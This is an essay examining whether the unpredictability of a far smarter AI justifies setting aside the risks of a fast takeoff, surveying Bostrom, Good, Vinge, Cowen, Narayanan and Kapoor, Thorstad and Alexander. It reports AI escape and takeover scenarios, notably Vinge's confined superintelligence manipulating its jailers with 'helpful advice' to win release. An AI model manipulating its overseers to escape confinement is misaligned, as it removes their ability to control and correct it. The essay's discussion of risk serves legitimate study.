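# Can the risks of a fast takeoff to superintelligence be dismissed because a far smarter system cannot be predicted?

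## What a fast takeoff is, and what it means to be unable to predict a smarter system

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one. The definition covers social skill, planning and invention as well as calculation, so a chess program that beats every human player falls far short of it. In *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave several reasons to think that machines could reach this level: an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, programs are easy to copy, and each copy can start with everything its predecessors learned. His 2014 book of the same title supplied much of the field's vocabulary.

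Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A takeoff is fast if it leaves people little time to observe what is happening and respond. People have long disagreed about how dangerous a fast takeoff would be, though many of them argue from the same premise, that nobody can predict how a far more intelligent system would behave. Whether that premise supports any conclusion about the danger depends on exactly what people cannot predict and what else they assume.

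### Takeoff and its speeds

Bostrom's book classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from a roughly human-level machine to one whose intelligence is "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal", which is a higher bar than outdoing the best individual people. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the rival terms, explains that the length matters on Bostrom's account because decades, unlike minutes or days, would give governments time to react and let engineers test somewhat stronger systems one after another, without everything depending on a single test.

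The exact boundaries matter less than how quickly people can respond. A four-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but it would be fast for most practical purposes, since few legislatures pass a major law on a new technology in that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues more generally that institutions would have to settle hard questions without time for long deliberation or trial and error.

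Other writers measure takeoff speed differently. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated concentration as much as speed. Yudkowsky expected a single system to outstrip the world's capacity to control it, while Hanson expected many projects to advance more or less together. Hanson still thought the economy might then double within months.

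These definitions can classify the same future in opposite ways. Suppose that world output doubles over four years, and that the best AI then goes from human level to superintelligence within a day. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition and a fast one by Bostrom's. Bostrom's definition is more useful for asking whether people would have time to respond to the machine itself.

### The feedback loop

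The main reason for expecting a fast takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, compressing years of progress into months or less.

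The argument that each machine can design a better successor does not establish how long each design takes or how much better each successor is. Bostrom's 2009 essay reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours by assuming that each cycle runs faster than the one before. That assumption may fail, because improvements may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth models include both effects, which work in opposite directions.

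Speed also depends on when the loop starts to matter. Bostrom's book calls this point the crossover, after which most of the system's further improvement comes from its own work rather than from outsiders. In *Superintelligence 6*, part of a 2014 series of notes on the book, the AI forecaster Katja Grace used Google to illustrate how far from crossover an organisation can be. If Google makes finding things with its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them about 0.05% of their time, so the next one arrives only slightly sooner. If Google's products did nearly everything for its staff, a 10% improvement in all of them would make the staff almost 10% more productive, and the feedback would become noticeable. Grace thought Bostrom had not shown that an AI project would reach that stage quickly. At the time, AI did almost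 none of the work of AI research.

Good opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and did not offer the loop as a reason to hold back. The paper's best-known sentence calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### The wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, objected to that condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He quoted Good and argued that people could no more expect to use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees could expect to use people. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and, in his view, existing models of the future stop working.

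Vinge's evidence for that last claim came from fellow novelists. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, and they had once been able to set their most extravagant ideas millions of years in the future. As they took the prospect of superhuman minds seriously, they could no longer extrapolate nearly as far before they met "an opaque wall across the future". Even interplanetary empires now seemed to lie beyond human affairs, as galactic ones always had.

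Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind would be like a human one but run much faster. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind, which Vinge found hard to describe except by analogy. A dog's mind running at very high speed, he suggested, might live through a thousand years of thought without reaching one human insight. Vinge described the future beyond superhuman intelligence as unknowable, but he took no comfort from that and still made forecasts. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, thought its arrival might surprise even the researchers involved, and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result.

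Later authors often treated Vinge's idea and Good's as one. Yudkowsky distinguished them in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2007). Good's idea is that greater intelligence can be used to create still greater intelligence. Vinge's is that a future with smarter minds in it will be far stranger than people imagine or, in its strong form, that it is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what such a mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these ideas support each other and that the strong versions tend to conflict. Good's idea includes a prediction that superhuman machines would design better ones, so nobody can hold it firmly and also believe that nothing about such machines is predictable. A person can therefore expect a fast takeoff without accepting the strong form of Vinge's thesis.

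### What people may be unable to predict

"Nobody can predict it" is ambiguous between the system's arrival, its behaviour and its effects on people.

Predictions about arrival cover both its date and its speed. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. The window Vinge predicted has four years left. A mistaken date does not refute the reasoning about the self-improvement loop. Even with a correct date, we would not know what the machine will do once it exists.

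Predicting a system's behaviour is also different from predicting its effects. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not say which moves it would make, but they knew it would play to win. *Vingean uncertainty* is the term for this condition, in which people become less sure of a smarter agent's exact actions but more sure of where those actions will lead. Chess has fixed rules, and the programmers had chosen the goal, so the case proves only that people can know more about the outcome than about the moves. Conversely, an employer might know exactly which tasks a new machine will perform but have no idea what will happen to the people who used to perform them.

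There are also degrees of not knowing. With a fair die, anyone can list the six outcomes and give each a chance of one in six. Someone deciding whether to join a new company has no such odds. A friend who looks at start-ups in general will offer one estimate of its chances, a friend who knows the founders will offer another, and no procedure settles which is right. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Deep uncertainty is a related term for situations in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would supply them. In cases of plain ignorance, people cannot even list the main outcomes. A parent who connected the family computer to the internet in 1995 could not have given odds on how it would change a teenager's life, because nobody had thought of most of what later happened.

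Writers on superintelligence claim different degrees of ignorance. Bostrom's 2009 essay treats the arrival of human-level AI as a case of Knightian uncertainty. It might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and since nobody could say which, the sensible response was to give some real credence to each. In the strong form of the wall, we cannot even list the possible outcomes, so we have nothing to assign credence to. Vinge himself listed outcomes, including extinction, so he does not seem to have believed in the strong form.

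### Three claims that are easy to run together

The debate involves three claims: that people cannot predict the system's behaviour, that they cannot rule out harm, and that precautions are worth taking. Moving from each claim to the next requires an additional premise.

A family that brings home a stray dog cannot predict what it will do in the next hour. If the dog is a three-week-old puppy, this does not matter, because nothing it can do will hurt anyone. Unpredictable behaviour leads to possible harm only if some of the things the dog might do are harmful and nothing will stop it from doing them. If the dog is large and full-grown, the family cannot rule out a bite, but it does not follow that they should muzzle it day and night. That depends on how likely and how bad a bite would be, whether a muzzle works, and how much it would burden the dog and the family. They may be justified in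 keeping the dog on a lead near strangers but not in giving it away.

Whether an unpredictable AI is dangerous depends partly on whether people can confine it or constrain it with rules. The engineer Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would threaten the human status quo, but argued that people could use them safely by building rules into them or by confining them and examining what they produced. Vinge thought this could not work. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Vinge also expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Drexler and Vinge could agree completely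 about how unpredictable a machine is and still disagree about whether confinement and rules can make it safe.

The second gap concerns what precautions require us to give up. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, found that the book had hardly settled whether a rapid intelligence explosion would occur. Brundage still judged that serious safety research was warranted at once, because keeping such systems safe would be hard even if they were decades away. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If only the interests of people who already exist count, Bostrom's models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The two judgments are compatible because they concern different precautions. Brundage recommended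 research, which requires little sacrifice, whereas Bostrom was weighing delay, during which people would die waiting. Someone can therefore reject a long delay without dismissing the risk, that is, without treating its probability as too low to justify any precaution.

People who agree that a far smarter system is unpredictable have drawn three different conclusions. Some hold that the future beyond such a system is unknowable and that people should set the risk aside. Others hold that, because the future is unknowable, no one can assume the risk is absent. A third group holds that people cannot manage what they cannot predict, so once a superintelligence exists, they could not rely on any safeguard on it.

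## The case for setting the risk aside because the future is unknowable

Those who would set the risk aside argue that people know too little about a future with superintelligence to justify large sacrifices now. They can argue this without showing that superintelligence would be safe. Some of their reasons concern how likely a catastrophe is, some concern only whether anyone can estimate that likelihood, and some concern what people would give up by taking precautions.

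### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known version of the case in a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Cowen calls AI a transformational advance and expects it to upset most people's lives, though he thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

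Cowen argues from history that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had much idea of what would follow. People can imperfectly forecast the short-run effects of a radical technology, but no one is good at forecasting the medium or long run. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen suggests it contributed to the Wars of Religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

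He concludes from this that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He declines to rebut the arguments for catastrophe premise by premise because he thinks prolonged argument of this kind creates an illusion of predictability.

Cowen also argues that thoughtful people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than adaptation. Someone in 1900 imagining a city full of cars could picture the collisions at once, but would have needed much longer to think of traffic lights, driving tests and compulsory insurance. Cowen argues that the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the worse it looks to them, because they cannot see how everything would fit together. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that social order grows out of countless adjustments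 that no single mind could plan.

This last point is the most useful part of the essay. If a person fears AI mainly because they have failed to imagine a good outcome, that fear should carry less weight. It is unclear how much less, though, and people also fail to imagine harms. The person in 1900 who failed to foresee traffic lights would not have foreseen that petrol fumes would put lead into children's blood either.

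The step from "every specific scenario is unlikely" to "extinction is unlikely" is weaker. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet the top card is red half the time. Extinction likewise covers many scenarios, so it could be likely even if each of them is unlikely. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, based his reply to Cowen on a similar point, that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect that things will be fine.

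Cowen's historical examples could fill the gap, since people benefited on balance from fire and the printing press. But inferring from that track record requires him to predict that AI will resemble those cases. The blogger titotal describes a problem with a similar inference in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear.

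The philosopher Justin Weinberg made a related objection in *Thinking about Life with AI*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He argued that it is already a bold prediction to say that AI will overturn most people's lives and that its effects will be as hard to foresee as those of fire. He added that uncertainty does not make speculation pointless, and cited a 1950 *Popular Mechanics* article about life in the year 2000, which he credited with anticipating wider use of plastics and easier-to-clean fabrics. A reader replied that the article had actually predicted plastic dishes that melt down the drain and a housewife who cleans the sofa with a hose. The exchange probably supports Cowen's position more than Weinberg's, but only Cowen's claim that people forecast badly.

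Cowen does not dismiss the risk altogether. In the same essay he supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and says he has funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. But he objects to halting or slowing AI.

His 2026 statements are less agnostic. In a keynote summarised in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he estimated that AI would raise economic growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs. These look like the medium-term forecasts that he said in 2023 nobody makes well. If the growth forecast is right, it gives some reason to doubt that AI will transform the world quickly, but that reason depends on knowing how economies absorb technology, not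 on agnosticism. It is also indirect evidence about takeoff, since AI could improve very fast inside a few laboratories while the wider economy grew at 2.5%.

According to Matthew Yglesias (2026) in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Cowen has also been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias answered that such people had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off. Share prices are a poor test of this disagreement, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful and then perhaps kill everyone has good reason to own AI shares in the meantime and could not collect on a bet that humanity will end.

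### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a narrower claim than Cowen's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because no known method can justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

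An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Those records form a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. Extinction through AI has no good reference class. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

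A forecaster who has no past cases can sometimes calculate from a trusted model instead. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls with size. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government.

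That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and strong records in forecasting, tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published chart.

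Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why we can't use track records to decide whose forecasts of rare events to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives an event's true probability, and a second does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. But if the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she will face very rare events so seldom that her overall score barely suffers. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart confidently under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

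*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check whose predictions about AI progress were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of near-term milestones for that reason. The argument supports forecasts of human extinction only if people who predict milestones well can also predict extinction well, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that they can.

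If these arguments work, they discredit an estimate of one in a million as much as an estimate of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor offer two reasons to think that published estimates are too high: people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Those reasons might justify lowering the estimates, but they do not show by how much.

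Narayanan and Kapoor use a political principle to get from unreliable estimates to a policy. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who proposes such a restriction must therefore justify the probability behind it, while opponents do not owe an equal justification. A person can accept or reject this principle whether they think the risk is high or low.

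A reader of the essay objected that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They had written that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase existential risk, and it is hard to see how they could know that if the subject is as uncertain as they say. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

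### The precautions that sceptics accept

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that they did not want governments to do nothing. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sets out what governments should do and compares AI to electricity and the internet. They stressed in a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

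In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does great harm by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. The example fits poorly with setting speculative risks aside, because the astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by continuing to measure.

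Their main policy is resilience, which means acting now so that society can later absorb shocks from any source. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, more technical expertise in government and better defences for critical infrastructure. They hope people who disagree about superintelligence can agree on all of these measures.

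They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if they fail. They also cautiously recommend promoting competition and open models, with readiness to change course, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. This recommendation depends on their belief that the feared kind of superintelligence is unlikely, so someone who doesn't share that belief has no reason to accept the recommendation.

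That belief rests on claims about how technology spreads. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays. They also expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would never get a more responsible job.

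Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly transform employment, but it offers much less protection against a system that acts without permission. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm. They have human attackers in mind, but a misaligned AI that broke into computer systems would not have to wait either.

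In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan object specifically to burdensome restrictions. They allow that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification for it when the harm has not yet appeared, when less restrictive measures would work, when the burden falls on people who are not responsible for the harm, or when a government bypasses its normal procedures. They regard voluntary testing of AI models before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. By these criteria, mandatory approval of every new model would need a far stronger justification.

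They do not set the risk aside, and they have become more explicit about what would change their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and that people should take that possibility seriously. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation whose work will include gathering evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still want resilience to be central, within a broad set of defences that includes alignment.

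### Who has to prove what

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a direct reason for assigning a low probability to the hypothesis that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. Its proponents therefore need strong evidence that such growth will happen, not just that it is physically possible or that nothing rules it out.

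Proponents must show in particular that growth would continue, but rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 implied that population would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern continued. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion. He gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow too, including that good ideas become harder to find.

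Thorstad then examines the arguments that might meet the burden. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a fairly small advantage in ability over the average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, whereas an intelligence explosion would require the pattern to hold through many rounds of improvement.

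Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers a more detailed argument, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the quality-weighted effort going into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of each further improvement (recalcitrance). Suppose the system does its own design work, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If difficulty stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to *I*, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If difficulty falls as 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Bostrom's own example adds a constant effort from people outside the system, so the early doublings shorten less sharply. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, intelligence has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and it becomes infinite at 18.

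The case for a fast takeoff therefore depends on whether improvements get easier as the system gets smarter. Bostrom supported the assumption that they do by arguing that computing power had doubled about every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort had risen steeply, and that doubling a computer's transistors does not double its intelligence.

This is a serious argument for a low probability, but the result depends on which past cases one starts from. Thorstad's examples come from growth that levelled off. Over the very long run, world economic output has grown at an accelerating rate, and someone who starts from that record will find further acceleration less extraordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that the choice of reference class comes down to intuition also applies here. It is difficult to use their argument and Thorstad's together at full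 strength, because if no past cases bear on AI, none of them can support a low starting probability.

The hypothesis Thorstad argues against also requires more than a fast takeoff. Suppose AI went from human level to well beyond the best human experts in four months and then stopped improving. The hypothesis would be false, since the system would not be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but governments would still have had almost no time to respond. A reader could accept all of Thorstad's arguments against sustained explosive growth and still think such a takeoff fairly likely.

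Thorstad recognises that people can argue for existential risk without an intelligence explosion, but thinks the case is harder to make. If AI advances slowly, rival projects and the public have time to react, so a single system is less likely to dominate. If the system is less powerful, someone must show how it could destroy humanity, and Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. If the danger is distant, later generations will know more about it and may be better able to deal with it. These are good reasons to demand detail, and evidence about how much AI contributes to AI research could provide some of it.

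### Pascal's mugging

Some people would say that none of this matters, because the stakes are so large that even a tiny probability of catastrophe should dominate our decisions. The usual objection is a puzzle that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging.

A stranger says he will use magical powers to kill 10³⁰ people unless you give him five dollars. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10²⁰. Multiplying the two numbers gives an average of ten billion deaths if you refuse, so you should apparently pay. If you lower the probability, he can name a larger number of victims. You would also have to pay everybody else who made up a threat of the same size, including someone who threatened to kill as many people if you paid the first stranger. Multiplying probability by harm cannot be a sound way to decide if it produces these results.

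Narayanan and Kapoor make the same kind of objection using Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Some people include the loss of all possible future lives in the harm of extinction. By that reasoning, existential risk would always have to be everyone's top priority.

The objection defeats the argument that superintelligence demands action merely because nobody can rule out a disaster. But it does not show that the probability of disaster is as small as the one in the mugger puzzle. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill all eight billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 80 million deaths, without counting future people. The puzzle is irrelevant to a probability that high, and the dispute is then about evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a figure of 1% would have drastic implications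 even if one considered only catastrophes short of extinction, which is why they put so much work into showing that the figure has no basis.

A low probability also does not make a precaution foolish by itself. The chance of dying on a single short car journey is well below one in a million, but sensible people still wear seat belts, because crash records show that the danger is real and fastening a belt takes almost no effort. Pascal's mugger gives no evidence for his threat and relies only on its size. People who want action on superintelligence can escape the comparison with him by describing how a catastrophe would happen and giving evidence for each step.

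### Whether refusing to act is an option

Cowen expected critics to ask whether he would board an aeroplane with no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do. Americans have lived for decades with their country's dominance and without radical technological change. He thinks AI will end that technological stability, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan are already straining American dominance. Since people can't avoid the uncertainty, he asks whether they will at least get something in return. AI could make intelligence much more widely available and help with other existential risks, so he concludes that "we should take the plunge".

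This argument is about the downsides of caution, and it would be equally strong whether the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% or 10%. It is also incomplete, because even if the world cannot stay as it is, developers and governments can still affect how fast AI advances and which safeguards come with it. Similarly, people who have to fly can still choose the aircraft, ask for an inspection and wait for a storm to pass.

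Self-driving cars show that there is a middle course between stopping a technology and rushing into it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Waymo put its cars on the road cautiously and became the industry's leader in safety. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Regulators allowed the cars but still intervened with the companies. However, a car crash is visible and local, and engineers can learn from it before the next one, while a fast takeoff might not allow a second attempt.

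Uncertainty can be a reason to keep options open. LawAI, a research institute on law and artificial intelligence, argues for this on the grounds that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that its capabilities and risks are profoundly uncertain, and that governments will have to oversee it to some degree. A government that prepares now can still decide later that it doesn't need to act, but if it waits until a fast takeoff has begun, it may not have time to prepare.

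Cowen opposes proposals to slow AI development by pointing to international rivalry. In 2023 he asked whether Americans should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and said he saw no prospect of international cooperation. According to the summary of his March 2026 article in The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", America's enemies will not slow down.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rivalry forces countries to neglect safety. When a country lets businesses use AI carelessly, most of the accidents happen there, so its government has a reason to be careful. They compare nuclear weapons, which set off an arms race, with nuclear power, which did not. But they exclude military AI from their analysis, and they are writing about accidents in ordinary use. If one country's superintelligence escaped control, the whole world could suffer, and that country would bear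 only part of the harm from its carelessness.

Kapoor and Narayanan give Cowen some support in their 2026 essay, where they argue that foreign adversaries can match the leading American systems within months, so restrictions gain little time. A few months hardly matter over decades of gradual progress, but in a four-month takeoff they might be all the time anyone had to test the system. Rivalry is also a much stronger argument against some precautions than others. A country that halts research for years may well lose its lead, but one that makes its laboratories guard their models against theft gives up very little speed and denies its rivals a shortcut.

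## The case that ignorance cannot show the risk to be absent

The case against dismissing the risk of superintelligence out of ignorance fits into three lines:

1. Anyone who dismisses a risk needs grounds for thinking that its probability is low.
2. Not knowing what will happen supplies no such grounds.
3. So not knowing what will happen cannot justify dismissing the risk.

This conclusion counts only against the argument that we needn't worry about superintelligence because nobody can predict it. Someone who accepts the conclusion can still think that superintelligence will probably be safe, and can still reject a particular precaution as too expensive. It is also no objection to people who have other grounds for discounting the risk, as Thorstad does when he argues from evidence that rapid growth usually stops.

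### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander named that inference in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten replying to Cowen's essay. The safe uncertainty fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody has any idea how they will go. Alexander thought people had reasoned this way for years about when advanced AI would arrive, treating an unknown date as a distant one. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, so he too thought humanity would probably survive, but he objected that Cowen's uncertainty gave no reason to expect it.

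Alexander could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three readings of it. Perhaps Cowen meant that things hardly ever threaten to kill all of humanity, and that under so much uncertainty no argument is strong enough to raise that low starting probability. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what was about to happen, but few people would conclude that the ship was safe. There is no record of how such visits usually go, or of what usually happens when someone builds a machine more intelligent than people.

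Or Cowen may have meant that the future could go in a hundred ways, and that extinction has about a 1% chance because it is only one of them. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium for their reactor. They might have died long ago and left the ship drifting. A person could push the calculated chance of an attack below half a percent by inventing more stories like these, but that wouldn't make an attack any less likely. The calculation works only if the stories are equally detailed and equally likely.

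The last possibility is that Cowen was treating anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Alexander's counterexample is the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors announced that there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. They had found no study showing that it did, but nobody had yet looked. When people can't prove a claim either way, they have to make a best guess, and sometimes they have good grounds for one. For example, an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most substances don't.

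Cowen's words are closest to the argument about many scenarios, but he also appealed to the history of fire and the printing press. Answering that appeal requires historical evidence.

### Rival base rates

People have made about a hundred major inventions since they began to farm, and none has killed everyone. Alexander counters that about a dozen times, a more intelligent species of hominid, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, has replaced a less intelligent one and wiped it out each time. Depending on which record we use, we would conclude that superintelligence will almost certainly spare us or almost certainly kill us. Writers on the forum LessWrong call trading comparisons like these "reference class tennis".

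Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating a chance from a short record. If *k* of *n* past cases went badly, it estimates the chance that the next one will go badly as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives about 1% (1/102) for the inventions and about 93% (13/14) for the hominids.

Neither record fits superintelligence well. No hominid species designed its successor. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* shared part of East Africa for several hundred thousand years, and many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA, so it is too simple to say that newer species wiped out older ones. The inventions were nearly all tools that did nothing until someone used them. Their record is also biased, because any civilisation that survives to look back over its inventions will find that none killed everyone, however dangerous inventing is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019),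 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, reports hearing AI researchers argue that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have, an argument he thought hardly worth refuting.

Cowen complained that his critics were not reasoning historically. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, tried to do so in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and pointed to false alarms early in the Cold War, when a flock of geese could nearly set off the American warning system. He agreed with Cowen that the uncertainty was tremendous and gave no single scenario much weight. But he argued that people don't need a detailed scenario to want reliable control over a weapon that powerful, and that AI developers did not know how to get it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within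 twenty years at about 5%. The nuclear comparison suggests what sort of precaution to take, though it does not produce that number. Aschenbrenner wanted a very large research effort on alignment and independent testing of new models, and he opposed an indefinite halt.

Someone who can't choose between the records could spread their trust over several, as the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell recommends in *X-Risk Agnosticism*. His candidates include humanity's record of survival, the views of experts and the fate of earlier hominids. He arrives at a range of roughly 0.1% to 5% for an existential catastrophe of any kind this century, and admits that the numbers are more or less made up. If a person puts 95% of their trust in the record of inventions and 5% in the hominids, the mixture comes to about 5.6%, and most of that comes from the hominids. To keep the estimate near 1%, the person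 needs a reason to give the hominids almost no weight, not just a reason to think inventions are a better comparison. The poor fit of the hominid case is such a reason, but to the extent that it is a good one, it depends on knowledge of how AI differs from a rival species.

### How low the probability has to be

Whether a probability counts as low depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of whatever people care about, and a precaution uses up 1 unit and halves the probability of the catastrophe. If that probability is *p*, the average loss from the catastrophe is 100*p* without the precaution and 50*p* with it. The precaution saves 50*p* on average, so it is worth taking when 50*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 2%.

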